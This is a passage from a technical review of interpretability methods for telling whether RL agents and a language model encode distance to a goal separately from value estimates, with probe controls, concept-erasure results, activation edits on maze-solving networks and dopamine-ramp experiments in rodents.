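| Blue | 1.2 | 4 | 0.8 |
| Blue | 1.2 | 6 | 0.6 |

Suppose three networks estimate these values perfectly. Network A's hidden state contains only the value. Network B has one unit for distance and one for the reward, and its value head subtracts 0.1 times the distance from the reward. Network C has one unit for value and one for the reward. In each network, the value head computes V = u·h + c, where h is the hidden state and u is the head's list of weights.

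The simplest control uses the value output as a regressor and measures how much the hidden state adds:

gain = R²(d from V and h) − R²(d from V)

When the probe reads the same layer as the value head, V is already a weighted sum of the units, so adding it to the probe changes nothing. The gain is the probe's R² minus the R² from V alone. V alone gives 0.73 here, and network A's probe does no better. The probes for B and C reach 1, a gain of 0.27.

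Another control decodes distance among states of equal value. The researcher groups states by V, subtracts each group's averages from d and h, and fits the probe to what remains. With m(V) as the average distance in a group, the score is

R² = 1 − Σ(d − d̂)²/Σ(d − m(V))²

Two of the states have a value of 0.8, but one is 2 moves from the goal and the other is 4. Network A's hidden state is the same for both, so its probe can only predict 3 for each and scores 0. The probes for B and C get both distances right.

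The reverse control decodes value among states at equal distance. With n(d) as the average value at distance d and V̂ as the probe's prediction, the score is

R² = 1 − Σ(V − V̂)²/Σ(V − n(d))²

In the layer that feeds the value head, this score is always 1, because the probe can use the same weights as the head. The control is more useful for a separate actor network, where a high score would show that the actor also encodes value beyond what distance explains. In a shared layer, the researcher can instead check whether the ordinary distance probe gives different outputs when the true distance is the same. When the goal is 2 moves away, network A's probe returns 3.3 for the red goal and 1.8 for the blue one. The other two probes return 2 for both.

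Finally, the researcher can remove the value head's direction from the hidden state and fit a new distance probe:

h′ = h − u(u·h)/(u·u)

After this change, the value head gives the same output for every state.

| Control | A: value only | B: distance and reward | C: value and reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary distance probe, R² | 0.73 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Gain over the value output | 0 | 0.27 | 0.27 |
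| Distance at equal value, R² | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Decoded distance at 2 moves, red and blue | 3.3 and 1.8 | 2 and 2 | 2 and 2 |
| Distance after removing the value direction, R² | 0 | 1.00 | 0 |

Network C passes most of these controls even though it has no separate distance code. Its probe computes the distance by subtracting the value from the reward and dividing by 0.1. Among states of equal value, the goal's colour is enough to identify the distance, because the blue goal is always farther away. Fitting a probe to red goals, freezing it and testing it on blue goals would distinguish B from C. For a blue goal 2 moves away, the probe would return 2 from network B and 0 from network C.

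### When the comparison fails

These controls reveal little when value and distance are almost perfectly correlated. If every goal gives the same reward, an accurate undiscounted critic assigns one value to each distance. The gain is then 0 for any network, and no two states have equal value but different distances. With a correlation of −0.99, value leaves only 2% of the variation in distance unexplained. The grid-cell agent's recordings may have this problem, because the agent's reward never varied.

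Widening the value groups gives more states to compare, but it also lets value and distance vary together within a group again. With a penalty of 0.1 per move, a group that spans 0.3 in value can contain states whose distances to the same goal differ by up to 3 moves. A network that encodes only value could then appear to pass.

An inaccurate critic can also produce a gain. Suppose the true value falls linearly with distance, but the value head adds errors that are uncorrelated with the true value and have a quarter of its variance. The head's output then predicts distance with an R² of 0.8. If the hidden state also contains a cleaner value signal, the probe can use it to raise R² by up to 0.2 without any separate distance code.

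The critic's mistakes can also help separate distance from value, because they give states at the same distance different value estimates even when all rewards are equal. If the decoded distance is too short wherever the critic overestimates the value, the probe may be reading the value estimate. However, both errors could also come from the agent misjudging its position.

Discounting creates another false gain. In the earlier example with γ = 0.9, a straight line fitted to the value V predicts distance with an R² of 0.72. If the hidden state also contains the logarithm of V, the probe can recover the distance exactly, which raises R² by 0.28 even though the logarithm adds no information beyond V. The comparison should therefore use a flexible curve fitted to V rather than a straight line, and the matched groups should be narrow.

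### Erasing value from the hidden state

Removing the value head's direction may leave value information elsewhere. If network A had a second copy of the value in a unit that the head ignores, a new probe could read that copy and still reach an R² of 0.73. The result also depends on the units' scales. In network B, dividing the distance unit's activity by 10 and multiplying its weight by 10 leaves the value estimate unchanged but lowers the R² after removal from 1.00 to 0.73.

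*Concept erasure* is a family of methods for removing a chosen kind of information from a network's hidden state. *LEACE* (2023) introduced a method of the same name that makes the smallest change, on average, that stops any linear probe from predicting the target better than a constant guess. It can also remove a continuous quantity such as value, if the researcher measures the probe's error by least squares. When value is a weighted sum of the hidden units, the formula reduces to

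h′ = h − Cov(h, V)·(V − V̄)/Var(V)

Here V̄ is the average value. The method predicts each unit's activity from the value by linear regression and subtracts the prediction. This also removes linear copies of the value that the value head does not use. *MidSteer* (2026) shows that deleting a concept's direction is a special case of LEACE, for data with zero mean, equal variances and no correlations between units.

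LEACE and the regression on value give the same answer for a linear probe on this layer. The value output and the edited hidden state are uncorrelated and together contain the same linear information as the original, so

R²(d from h) = R²(d from V) + R²(d from h′)

In the invented data, LEACE reduces network B's score from 1.00 to 0.27, although B has a unit that encodes only distance. LEACE subtracts the part of that unit's activity that value can predict, which is most of it. A large drop after erasing value therefore doesn't show that the network lacked a separate distance code.

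Erasure can also introduce value information into the distance code. Before LEACE, network B's distance unit reads 2 for both the red goal and the blue goal when they are 2 moves away. After LEACE, it reads 2.7 for the red goal and 4.2 for the blue one. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves a similar result for two yes-or-no labels that tend to occur together, such as "near" and "high value". If an edited representation carries no linear information about value overall but still carries some about distance, it must also carry information about value among the near states, the far states or both.

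He and colleagues used chest X-rays to demonstrate the problem. About 88% of the images with a chest tube also showed a collapsed lung, compared with 11% of those without a tube. After they used LEACE to remove information about the tube, other models could still detect the tube among images with the same diagnosis. Their alternative removes only the information about the tube that the diagnosis doesn't already provide.

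In the maze, the corresponding method would remove the part of the hidden state that varies with value among states at equal distance. On the invented data, it lowers network A's distance score to 0 and leaves the scores of networks B and C at 1.00. C's score matches B's because its two units contain the same linear information. The method works only if value varies among states at equal distance. Otherwise it removes nothing, and even network A passes.

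All of these methods are linear, and value may survive in a nonlinear form. *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* (2026) reports that after one attempt at nonlinear erasure, neural-network probes performed at chance, but a support vector machine, another type of classifier, still recovered the information with about 80% accuracy. Researchers should therefore try several kinds of probe before concluding that value is gone. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) tested its own method this way. On a dataset where always guessing the more common answer is right 50.1% of the time, a neural network reached 52.9% accuracy, a support vector machine 56.0% and a nearest-neighbour classifier 57.3%.

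LEACE's guarantee is exact only for the data used to fit the eraser. He et al. fitted their eraser on one group of people, used a second group to train models to recover the erased information, and tested those models on a third. A maze study could divide its episodes in the same way. It should also remove a random direction for comparison, in case removing any direction makes distance harder to decode.

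### Other quantities that change with distance

A decoded distance could also reflect something other than true distance or value. Sakib and colleagues checked whether the policies of the agents with attention compute shortest routes through landmarks. The landmark that min-plus decoding would choose received 1.59 times as much attention as expected by chance in one agent and 1.43 times in another. But the landmark nearest the goal received more, at 2.52 and 1.85 times chance. They concluded that the policies attend to the area around the goal and don't compute routes.

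Elapsed time also needs a control. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) addresses a similar problem in language models. Its probes predict which hidden states from a model's written reasoning will work when inserted elsewhere, and early states work more often. As a control, the paper shuffles the labels among states at the same position in the reasoning and retrains the probes. The original probes did better than the retrained ones in all 50 cases. In a maze, a researcher could shuffle the distances among states with the same number of elapsed steps. A probe that only tracks time would do no better with the real distances than with the shuffled ones.

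Recent reward can make a probe misleading when the agent reappears at a random place after each success. The agent is often far from the goal just after a reward and close to it just before the next one, so a network that tracks the time since the last reward has some information about distance. The researcher can add this time and the latest reward to the regression, or compare states where both are the same.

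A probe could use the goal's size in the camera image even if the network hasn't worked out a distance. An object half a metre wide fills about 14 degrees of the view at two metres and 7 degrees at four. But the agent might also judge distance by apparent size, in which case adjusting for size would remove part of a genuine distance signal. It is better to vary the object's real width between episodes and test with the goal out of sight. If the probe gives the same distance for a one-metre object at four metres and a half-metre object at two, it is probably reading apparent size.

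## Experiments that separate the critic from the policy

The controls on probes all use recordings from a trained network. Other experiments change the training so that the critic can't shape the policy's hidden state, or they edit the hidden state while the agent chooses its moves.

### How critic training can put distance into a shared layer

When an actor and critic share layers, each update reduces a weighted sum of the actor's loss and the critic's squared error. If the value head computes V̂ = u·h + c, as in the previous section, and the target for this state is R, the critic's part of the update pushes h in the direction

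(R − V̂)·u

Over many updates, this spreads states with different values out along u.

The policy may not need to distinguish squares at different distances from the goal. In the five-by-five grid with the goal in the top right corner, the best move is "right" on the other four squares in the top row. An actor trained alone could give these four squares the same hidden state, and then no probe could tell them apart. But at γ = 0.9 their values are 1, 0.9, 0.81 and 0.73, and the value head can't produce four different numbers from one hidden state. Critic training therefore has to give the squares different hidden states, and a probe on the shared layer can then read the distance to the goal along the row.

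But an actor doesn't have to merge the squares, so distance might remain decodable without a critic. Researchers can measure the critic's contribution by giving the actor and critic separate networks, or by letting them share layers but blocking the critic's training signal before it reaches those layers.

Several groups have separated the two networks, mainly to improve performance. Most of this work builds on proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common actor-critic algorithm that limits how far each update can change the policy. Cobbe and colleagues introduced phasic policy gradient in 2020, and Raileanu and Fergus introduced IDAAC in 2021. *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (Garcin, McInroe and colleagues, 2025) reports that both groups found that agents with separate networks needed less experience to learn and did better on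 new levels of a game. Raileanu and Fergus also found that, among PPO agents with shared layers, those with larger value errors tended to do better on new levels.

An actor can be trained to predict value even when the critic is a separate network. Phasic policy gradient alternates between ordinary PPO updates and an extra phase that trains the actor's network to predict value through its own value head. A penalty keeps the action probabilities from changing much during this phase. A distance decoded from such an actor could therefore still be a by-product of value training.

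### What separated networks encode

Garcin and colleagues compared shared and separate networks on Procgen, a set of 16 video games that generate a new level for each episode. They measured what each network's hidden state revealed using *mutual information*,

I(X;Y) = H(X) + H(Y) − H(X,Y)

where H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. Mutual information is zero when knowing X is no help in predicting Y, and it counts nonlinear relationships that a linear probe would miss. The table shows how four such measures changed when PPO agents had separate networks instead of a shared one.

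| Information in the hidden state about | Actor | Critic |
|---|---|---|
| Which training level the agent is in | −20% | +35% |
| The discounted reward still to come | +37% | +41% |
| The action taken between two consecutive states | +23% | −48% |
| The next hidden state | −96% | +324% |

The separate critic encoded more about the level and what would happen next, while the separate actor encoded more about actions and almost nothing about its own next hidden state. The separate networks also used their parameters more efficiently and outperformed a shared network with four times as many.

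Garcin and colleagues explain this split with an invented task in which an agent inspects parts on an assembly line and accepts or rejects each one. Correct decisions earn more than mistakes, and accepting a faulty part ends the episode. They define an ideal representation as the smallest one that allows the lowest possible loss. The actor's ideal representation has two states, one for parts it should accept and one for those it should reject. The critic's has one state for each possible value.

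Suppose a correct decision earns 1, a mistake earns nothing and there is no discounting. If five parts are left, the best policy will earn 5 whether the current part is good or faulty. The critic therefore needs only the number of parts left, but an actor that received only this number couldn't distinguish good parts from faulty ones. It would have the same problem as the agent on a line that has the distance to its goal but not the direction.

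Garcin and colleagues conclude that such an actor should reject every part, so that the episode doesn't end early. Whether that is better than accepting every part depends on the numbers. If 10% of parts are faulty and ten parts are left, rejecting everything earns 1 point on average, while accepting everything earns 5.9. Both fall well short of the 10 points that the best policy earns. The example shows only that information can be perfect for the critic and useless for choosing actions. A shared network can encode information for both the critic and the actor, because a real hidden state is much larger than either ideal representation.

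The 37% increase in the separate actor's information about value is surprising because the critic can influence this actor only through the baseline in its updates.

Garcin and colleagues considered two explanations. The critic's estimates might train the actor to extract value information from what it sees, or they might change the agent's behaviour so that it sees more situations that reveal value. To decide between these, they divided the value information in the actor's hidden state by the value information in its observations. This fraction didn't change significantly when they separated the networks, while the information in the observations increased. They conclude that, at least in PPO, the critic changes what the agent sees rather than what the actor extracts from it.

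In a maze, the hidden state of an actor network separate from the critic could carry information about value, and so about distance, simply because the actor's camera images do. Decoding distance from that hidden state would rule out the critic's training signal as a direct cause, but it would not show that the actor computes distance in order to steer. Fitting the same probe to the observations would help show how much of the distance information is already in the input, as it does for agents that receive their goal's coordinates.

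Garcin and colleagues also added training tasks to the actor. One of them, MICo, arranges hidden states according to differences in value. It usually increased the value information in the actor and generally lowered the actor's scores. But the value training in phasic policy gradient improved performance when it used large, varied batches of experience, so value information doesn't always hurt an actor's performance.

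None of these measurements is about distance, and the results are averages over 16 different games. The missing experiment would train the same maze agent with shared and with separate actor and critic networks, then compare how well probes decode distance from the two actors. The agents would need to perform about equally well, because wandering can by itself make distance hard to decode.

### A robot controller that learned without a critic

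A controller can also learn by imitation, with no reward and no critic. Subedi, Haroon and colleagues (2026), in *LCLA*, built one for a small wheeled robot that follows instructions such as "Navigate to the chair". They first trained a teacher policy with PPO in a simulated room. The teacher receives the goal's position relative to the robot, the robot's motion and the positions of nearby obstacles, but no camera images. It has three hidden layers of 512, 256 and 128 units, and its output sets the speeds of the two wheels.

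The student learned to produce the teacher's 256 middle-layer activities from a camera image and a written instruction. The teacher's remaining layers, which stayed fixed, turned these activities into wheel speeds. Training penalised numerical differences between the student's and teacher's activities, failures to match each student state with the right teacher state, and differences in the resulting wheel speeds.

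In the training room, the student reached its target in 90.4% of episodes and the teacher in 97.7%. In a room it had never seen, the student reached its target in 80.5%. Subedi and colleagues fitted linear probes to both sets of 256 activities, using 53,556 recorded states from 215 episodes. The probes decoded the distance to the goal from the teacher's activities with an R² of 1.000, but from the student's with an R² near zero. Yet when both sets of activities passed through the teacher's remaining layers, the steering directions agreed 84.3% of the time.

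Distance to the goal could be decodable from the teacher for two reasons. The teacher receives the goal's coordinates at every step, so its hidden layers could easily contain the distance. Learning distance would also have helped its critic estimate value, because the teacher earned 15 points for each metre of progress and lost points at every step depending on how far it was from the goal. The teacher's perfect score therefore doesn't favour any of the readings.

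The student is more informative. It learned to copy a hidden state that contained distance, but it didn't reproduce the distance in a linear form and could still reach the target. This may be because the robot only has to get close to a visible object while roughly facing it, and never has to decide when to stop, so it can succeed by turning towards the object and driving forward. The blind navigation agents do have to stop at the goal, and they failed to learn when to stop without information about their distance from it.

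The linear probes may also have missed distance information that only a nonlinear probe could read. They recovered almost no information about the goal's coordinates either, including how far the goal lies to the left or right, which should matter for steering. Yet the teacher's fixed layers, which include a hidden layer that a linear probe lacks, could evidently extract much of the steering direction from the same numbers.

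Even so, the result shows that a controller can steer to goals without a linearly decodable distance in the layer that drives its actions. This makes it more plausible that the distance decoded from some actor-critic agents is a by-product. It doesn't show that training with a critic would have made distance decodable from that layer, because Subedi and colleagues didn't train a matching student with a critic.

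### A language model in a grid

Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI language model, in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*. They gave the model a text drawing of a grid, with symbols for the walls, the agent and the goal, and asked it for the next move on a shortest route. The grids ranged from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15 squares. The model writes out some reasoning before it answers.

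Arghal and colleagues did not train the model further, so no critic learned to predict reward on their grids. The model has no value head and outputs only next-token probabilities. OpenAI may have used a critic when it earlier trained the model on other tasks, which could have left more general value information in the network.

To decode positions, Arghal and colleagues trained a probe to predict what was on a square from the model's activity and the square's coordinates. A probe with a hidden layer was right about 70% of the time overall. On 11-by-11 grids, it was right 75.7% of the time, compared with 39.1% for a linear probe. The decoded maps were blurred, with several squares near the true position labelled as the agent or the goal. When the probe had to pick one square for each, its choice was on average less than two squares from the correct one, even on the largest grids.

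They also fitted probes to the length of the shortest route. R² was between 0.36 and 0.47, and the average error was about three moves. Some of this accuracy may come from grid size, since larger grids contain longer routes. If the agent and goal are placed at random in open grids of the five sizes, size alone accounts for roughly a quarter of the variation in distance. Testing a probe within a single grid size would avoid this problem.

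After the model had written its reasoning, the accuracy of the decoded maps fell from about 75% to 60%, but the linear distance probe improved slightly, with R² rising from 0.42 to 0.47. If the probe obtained distance only by combining the decoded positions, it should have become worse too. However, the probe with a hidden layer had a smaller average error but a lower R². The model's reasoning may also have included a planned route, whose length would be another source of distance information.

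These results show that a modest amount of distance information can be decoded without a critic trained on the task. They don't rule out that the decoded distance reflects a value estimate in this model, because it may have learned to estimate how close it is to success without having a value head. Arghal and colleagues point out that the value of a square under the best policy changes steadily with its distance from the goal.

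Arghal and colleagues also tried to change the model's moves by *activation patching*, which replaces part of a network's activity with activity recorded on a different input. They changed the position of the agent or the goal so that a different move became correct, then copied activity from the model's run on one grid into its run on the other. Copying a single layer never changed the move in 456 attempts, although some attempts used the same layers and text positions as the probes. Copying all layers at once always changed it, but this replaced everything the model had computed about the grid at those positions, so the result doesn't show whether the change came from distance, value or location.

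### Moving the goal inside a maze-solving network

*Understanding and controlling a maze-solving policy network* (Mini, Grietzer, Turner and colleagues, 2023) examines a trained network with 15 convolutional layers, which process an image region by region. The network controls a mouse that is rewarded for reaching a piece of cheese. It sees the whole maze at every step and has no memory. During training, the cheese was always in the top right part of the maze. In new mazes with the cheese elsewhere, the mouse sometimes goes to it and sometimes to the top right corner.

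Mini and colleagues looked for features that predict this choice in mazes where the two routes split at some square. They fitted a logistic regression to 8,000 mazes and tested it on 2,000 more. Using four features, it predicted the choice correctly in 83.3% of mazes, while always predicting "cheese" would have been right in 69.1%. The mouse was less likely to go for the cheese when the path to it was longer and, at equal path distance, when the straight-line distance was longer.

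The evidence for the straight-line effect is weak. Path distance and straight-line distance usually increase together, so a regression can't easily separate their effects. Peli Grietzer (2023), in *Behavioural statistics for a maze-solving agent*, reanalysed the data with this problem in mind and found strong evidence for the effect of path distance but only weak evidence for the effect of straight-line distance. The strongest predictor in the original regression, how close the cheese was to the top right corner, also held up.

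Neither analysis tested whether value could explain these choices. An inaccurate value estimate could explain the straight-line effect, though an accurate one couldn't, because the discounted reward for reaching the cheese depends on the length of the path. The network was trained with a critic, and a critic may learn to rely on straight-line distance because it is easier to judge from an image and usually approximates path length well enough. The grid-cell agent's value map followed straight-line distance through walls, so this can happen. A critic that had only seen cheese in the top right might also underestimate the value of cheese elsewhere.

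A researcher could test this explanation by comparing the value head's output across mazes where the cheese is the same number of moves away but at different straight-line distances. If the output is higher when the cheese is closer in a straight line, the policy and the value estimate share a bias. If it isn't, the policy must be using something that the value estimate lacks. Mini and colleagues mention work on how often the policy and value heads agree but give no results from it.

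The edits inside the network concern the cheese's location rather than its distance. A layer halfway through the network has 128 *channels*, each a 16-by-16 grid of activities that corresponds roughly to the maze image. Activity in channel 55 is positive where the cheese is and negative elsewhere. When Mini and colleagues set one activity in this channel to a large positive number, the mouse often went to the matching place in the maze. This worked reliably for places in the upper right and less reliably elsewhere.

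Eleven channels seemed to track the cheese. To test whether they carry only its location, Mini and colleagues replaced the channels' activity with activity from another maze. The action probabilities changed by 0.88% on average if the cheese was in the same place in both mazes, and by 1.26% if it was in a different place. For eleven other channels the figures were 0.60% and 0.54%, so the cheese's location made no clear difference. The effect in the cheese channels is in the expected direction but small, and Mini and colleagues describe it as somewhat weaker than they expected.

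In another experiment, they recorded one layer's activity with and without the cheese and subtracted the difference throughout the maze. The mouse then mostly ignored the cheese. Subtracting the same difference also worked in other mazes with the cheese in the same place, but usually not when the cheese was elsewhere. Random changes of similar size made the mouse's behaviour incoherent, so the effect depended on the direction of the edit.

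A single value estimate can't explain why the mouse goes to an edited location, because it doesn't specify where anything is. Like the substituted goal code in the grid-cell agent, the edits show that the policy uses a representation of the goal's position. Critic training may still have helped create that representation, since predicting reward also requires information about where the cheese is. The edits presumably change the value estimate too, and recording it would show whether the critic relies on the same channels.

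*Localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze solving policy* (2023) found that many channels in the last convolutional layer of this network seem to encode which way to move. The directions lead to the cheese when it is in the top right, and often to the top right corner when the cheese is elsewhere. A policy that works this way needs the goal's position and the layout of the maze, but it may never compute a distance.

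### Activity that rises as objectives are completed

In Heist, another Procgen game, the agent collects up to three keys, always in the order blue, green and red, and each key opens a lock on the way to a gem. In a small convolutional network trained on this game with PPO, the average activity of some channels jumps whenever the agent collects something. In one channel it rose from −12.6 at the start of an episode to −0.8 near the end.

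A distance probe could use this rise, because the remaining route gets shorter as the agent completes its objectives. The jumps are evidence against the activity being a value estimate, although value also rises as the gem gets closer. Suppose the agent is 31 moves from the gem and its next move collects a key. At γ = 0.99, with a reward of 1 for the gem, its value rises from 0.740 to 0.747, the same 1% increase as on any other move along the route. A competent agent expects to collect the key, so collecting it shouldn't make an accurate value estimate jump. A count of the remaining objectives would jump, and so would activity that responds to the keys in the image.

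Edits to this network support a similar conclusion. In a maze with no locks, where the agent could go straight to any object, it normally took the blue key first 93% of the time. Adding 4.8 to every activation in one layer made it take the green key first 94% of the time, as if it had already collected the blue one. Subtracting 5.8 made it take the red key first 52% of the time. If higher activations simply meant higher value or more progress, lowering them should have kept the agent on the blue key, the first in its usual order.

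Setting the activity to zero in chosen parts of the maze made the agent avoid them, whichever object was there. The network therefore uses the spatial pattern of its activity, which a single value or distance could not encode. The rise in average activity summarizes this pattern, but the agent may not use the average itself. None of these experiments measured how the edits affected the value head's output.

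### Altering value and distance separately

A direct test would alter the value component of an agent's hidden state, then the part of the distance code that remains after removing value, and compare the effects. In a shared layer that feeds the value head, both edits are easy to calculate. With u as the value head's weights and w as the weights of a linear distance probe, the first edit,

h′ = h + k·u/(u·u)

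changes the value estimate by k. For the second, the researcher removes from w the part that points along u:

w⊥ = w − u(u·w)/(u·u)

The edit

h′ = h + m·w⊥/(w⊥·w⊥)

then changes the decoded distance by m moves and leaves the value estimate exactly as it was. The first edit may also change the decoded distance, because u and w usually overlap. Removing from u the part that points along w gives a third edit, which changes the value estimate alone.

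The effect on the agent's moves would then indicate which quantity its policy uses.

| Moves change after altering value alone | Moves change after altering distance alone | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | The policy uses value, and distance matters only as part of it |
| No | Yes | The policy uses distance information that isn't in the value estimate |
| Yes | Yes | The policy uses both, or something related to both |
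| No | No | The policy uses neither in this layer, or other copies make up for the edit |

The experiment needs a task where the agent's best action depends on distance. In an open grid, raising the decoded distance from 5 to 8 gives the agent no reason to turn left instead of right, even if its policy uses distance. A better test would be a fork between two goals, where the probe decodes the distance to one of them, or a task where the agent has to stop at the goal. In the stopping task, an edit could add three moves to the decoded distance while the agent is standing on its goal. If the agent then keeps moving, but stops as usual after random edits of the same size, its policy probably uses that distance.

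If the policy is also a linear layer on the same hidden state, as in the agents of Mirowski and colleagues, a researcher can use the trained weights alone to calculate how a change to that state immediately affects each action's score. In a recurrent agent, the researcher still has to run the network to see the effect on later moves.

The second edit doesn't always isolate distance. In the invented network with one unit for distance and one for the reward, the value estimate is the reward minus 0.1 times the distance. To add two moves without changing the value, the edit must also add 0.2 to the reward unit. This turns the hidden state for a red goal two moves away into the one for a blue goal four moves away. A change in behaviour could then come from the apparent goal colour rather than the distance. As a comparison, a researcher could change the reward unit alone.

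The test also becomes unreliable when value and distance are almost perfectly correlated, because w may then point almost entirely along u, and little of it remains once the part along u is removed. Changing the decoded distance by three moves could then require a very large change in the hidden state, which might disrupt the agent for unrelated reasons. Training with different reward sizes would make the two quantities easier to separate, as it does for probes. The edited activities should stay within the range that the network normally produces.

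When a distance code is edited in earlier layers, the effect on the value output can be measured along with the effect on the moves. If both change, the network probably uses distance to compute value. If only the moves change, the policy uses distance separately from the value estimate. Finding no effect would be harder to interpret, since no single-layer edit changed GPT-OSS-20B's moves. Erasure methods can remove linear copies of value within a layer, but other layers may still carry it.

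None of the studies described so far made this pair of edits. In the closest preparatory work, *Finding the estimate of the value of a state in RL agents*, Dumas, Laurito and colleagues (2024) looked for directions in the hidden layers of PPO agents that behave like value estimates. They had some success in the late layers of the critic network. The direct test also requires a value direction in the layers that the policy uses, and a distance direction separate from it.

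### Agents that choose actions by their value estimates

Agents without a separate actor usually pick the action with the highest *Q-value*, the total future reward expected if the agent takes that action now and follows its policy afterwards.

A decoded distance that comes from value is therefore not necessarily a by-product in these agents. Suppose the goal is three squares to the right and γ is 0.9. Moving right has a Q-value of 0.81, and moving left has a Q-value of 0.66 because the agent would have to come back. The agent moves right because that Q-value is 0.15 higher. When the goal is 20 squares away, the difference is only 0.03. Both the Q-values and the differences between them depend on distance, so a probe could decode distance from either.

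The differences between Q-values determine which action is best. Adding 0.1 to every Q-value raises their average, and with it the estimated value of the state, but doesn't change the best action. If the decoded distance depends only on the average, the agent isn't using it to choose its current move. If it depends on the differences, an edit that reverses them will reverse the agent's choice. This would show that value information controls the action, which fits both the value reading and the error reading.

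Doubling all the Q-values doubles the differences between them without changing the best action. An agent that samples actions with probabilities based on these differences would then choose more consistently. The direct test for a Q-value agent should therefore separately change the average of the Q-values, the size of their differences and their order, and check which changes also alter the decoded distance.

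## Changing reward and position while recording dopamine

As a rat or mouse approaches a reward, dopamine in its striatum often climbs for several seconds. The striatum is a region deep in the brain that helps select actions and learn from rewards. Researchers call this climb a *ramp*, and they have disagreed about whether it reflects the animal's closeness to the reward, the value of its situation or a reward prediction error. A decoded distance poses a similar problem, because several explanations fit a signal that changes steadily on the way to a goal. To decide between these explanations for dopamine ramps, neuroscientists have changed rewards, routes and positions while recording the signal.

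The *reward prediction error* compares what an agent expected before a move with what it received and expects afterwards:

δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

Here r is the reward for the move, and s and s′ are the states before and after it. In classic experiments by Schultz, which Karin and Alon summarise, dopamine neurons behaved as this formula predicts. They fired a burst after an unexpected reward. Once a cue reliably came before the reward, they fired the burst after the cue instead, and they fired less than usual if the reward then failed to arrive.

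Ramps seem to challenge the prediction-error theory, as Lloyd and Dayan (2015) explain in *Tamping Ramping*. An animal that has made the same trip many times can predict the whole ramp, and learning should remove any predictable error.

### Rats in mazes of different lengths

Howe, Tierney and colleagues (2013), in *Prolonged dopamine signalling in striatum signals proximity and value of distant rewards*, recorded dopamine in nine rats that ran through mazes for chocolate milk. They used fast-scan cyclic voltammetry, in which a carbon-fibre electrode in the striatum sweeps through a range of voltages ten times a second. This makes nearby dopamine molecules give up electrons and take them back, and the resulting current shows how much dopamine is present.

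The rats first learned a T-shaped maze. A click signalled the start of each run, and a tone halfway down the long arm indicated whether to turn left or right. Howe and colleagues mostly found dopamine ramps that began at the start of the run and ended after the rat reached the goal, rather than the short bursts they had expected at the click and at the goal. Ramps appeared in 75% of recordings from the lower, inner part of the striatum and 42% of those from the upper, outer part.

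Elapsed time can't explain these ramps. If dopamine rose at a fixed rate during each run, slow runs would end at a higher level than fast ones. In 2,273 runs with ramps, peak dopamine did not correlate with how long the run took. Dopamine rose more gradually on slow runs and reached about the same level, as it would if it tracked closeness to the goal.

Howe and colleagues then lengthened the arms of the T to make an M. They measured dopamine relative to its level just before each run, so the longer route should have produced a larger rise if every metre of progress added the same amount. Instead, the ramp stretched over the longer route and peaked at nearly the same level. This rules out the simplest proximity account, in which dopamine depends linearly on the number of metres left. They suggest that the signal is scaled to the length of the path.

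A steeply discounted value would also look much like this. At γ = 0.9, value rises by 0.86 between 20 moves and 1 move from the goal, and by 0.98 between 40 moves and 1. Doubling the length of the route adds only 14% to the rise, because value hardly changes far from the goal.

The reward tests show that the ramps don't depend only on distance, absolute or relative. One end of the maze gave 0.4 ml of milk and the other 0.1 or 0.2 ml, and the ramps became larger on runs to the larger reward. When Howe and colleagues swapped the amounts, the larger ramps moved to the other arm, sometimes within a few trials. Two rats also ran back and forth in an S-shaped maze, where the path had the same length and sequence of turns in both directions. Their ramps were still larger on the way to the larger reward.

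### How a prediction error can ramp

Both value and prediction errors can depend on reward size and distance, so a signal's sensitivity to them suggests value but does not establish it. The table uses the earlier maze, with a reward of 1, γ = 0.9 and no step penalty. Its last two columns give the prediction error for the next move, calculated with two discount factors.

| Moves to the goal | Value | Rise in value on the next move | Error with γ = 0.9 | Error with γ = 0.98 |
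|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.656 | 0.073 | 0 | 0.058 |
| 4 | 0.729 | 0.081 | 0 | 0.065 |
| 3 | 0.810 | 0.090 | 0 | 0.072 |
| 2 | 0.900 | 0.100 | 0 | 0.080 |

The value curve is *convex*, meaning it gets steeper towards the goal. At γ = 0.9 the discount cancels each rise, so the error is zero. If the brain calculates its errors with a discount factor closer to 1, the same curve gives a positive error that grows with every move. A curve that is, for any reason, steeper than the discount factor implies has the same effect. If value rose in a straight line, each move would add the same amount, so the rise in value wouldn't ramp.

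On this curve, each move raises the value by one ninth of its current level. If an animal moved at a steady speed, a signal for value and a signal for its rate of change would therefore have exactly the same shape. Doubling the reward would double both, so neither the ramps nor the reward tests of Howe and colleagues can distinguish them.

### Jumps, pauses and speed changes on a virtual track

An experiment can separate the two signals by altering how fast value changes. In *A unified framework for dopamine signals across timescales* (2019 preprint; revised version in *Cell*, 2020), Kim, Malik and colleagues did this with mice in virtual reality. Each mouse stood on a wheel with its head held still and watched a corridor with patterned walls move past. The scene moved at a constant speed whether or not the mouse ran, and the mouse received a drop of water near the end.

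Kim and colleagues made the dopamine neurons produce a protein that glows when a cell is active, and measured the glow in the neurons' fibres in the striatum. Over several days of training, the glow developed a ramp in the last three to four seconds before the reward.

On some trials the experimenters suddenly moved the mouse forward. Long and short jumps both ended at the same place, about 70% of the way along the track. Suppose a long jump takes the mouse from 10 moves away to 3 and a short one from 5 to 3, with the values in the table above. A value signal should step up to 0.81 after either jump and keep climbing. A signal that follows the rate of change of value should show a brief burst of 0.42 after the long jump and 0.15 after the short one, then fall back. Both bursts are larger than the rise on any ordinary move, which is at most 0.1.

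The dopamine recordings matched the rate of change. The long jump produced a burst 2.25 times as high as the peak of a normal ramp, and the short jump produced one 1.35 times as high. The mice adjusted their licking to the new location, so they were using the scene rather than elapsed time to predict the water.

On other trials the scene froze for five seconds at the same place. Value should stay constant during the freeze, and its rate of change should drop to zero. The dopamine signal fell to its baseline, then rose sharply again when the scene restarted. Kim and colleagues note that this test is less clear than the jumps in position, because a mouse might take the frozen scene to mean that no water was coming, which would lower the value too.

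The experimenters then made the animal's position jump by the same distance from three different starting points. The dopamine bursts were larger closer to the goal, as expected if the value curve is convex. The shape of the curve had to be inferred from the bursts because an animal's value estimate can't be measured directly.

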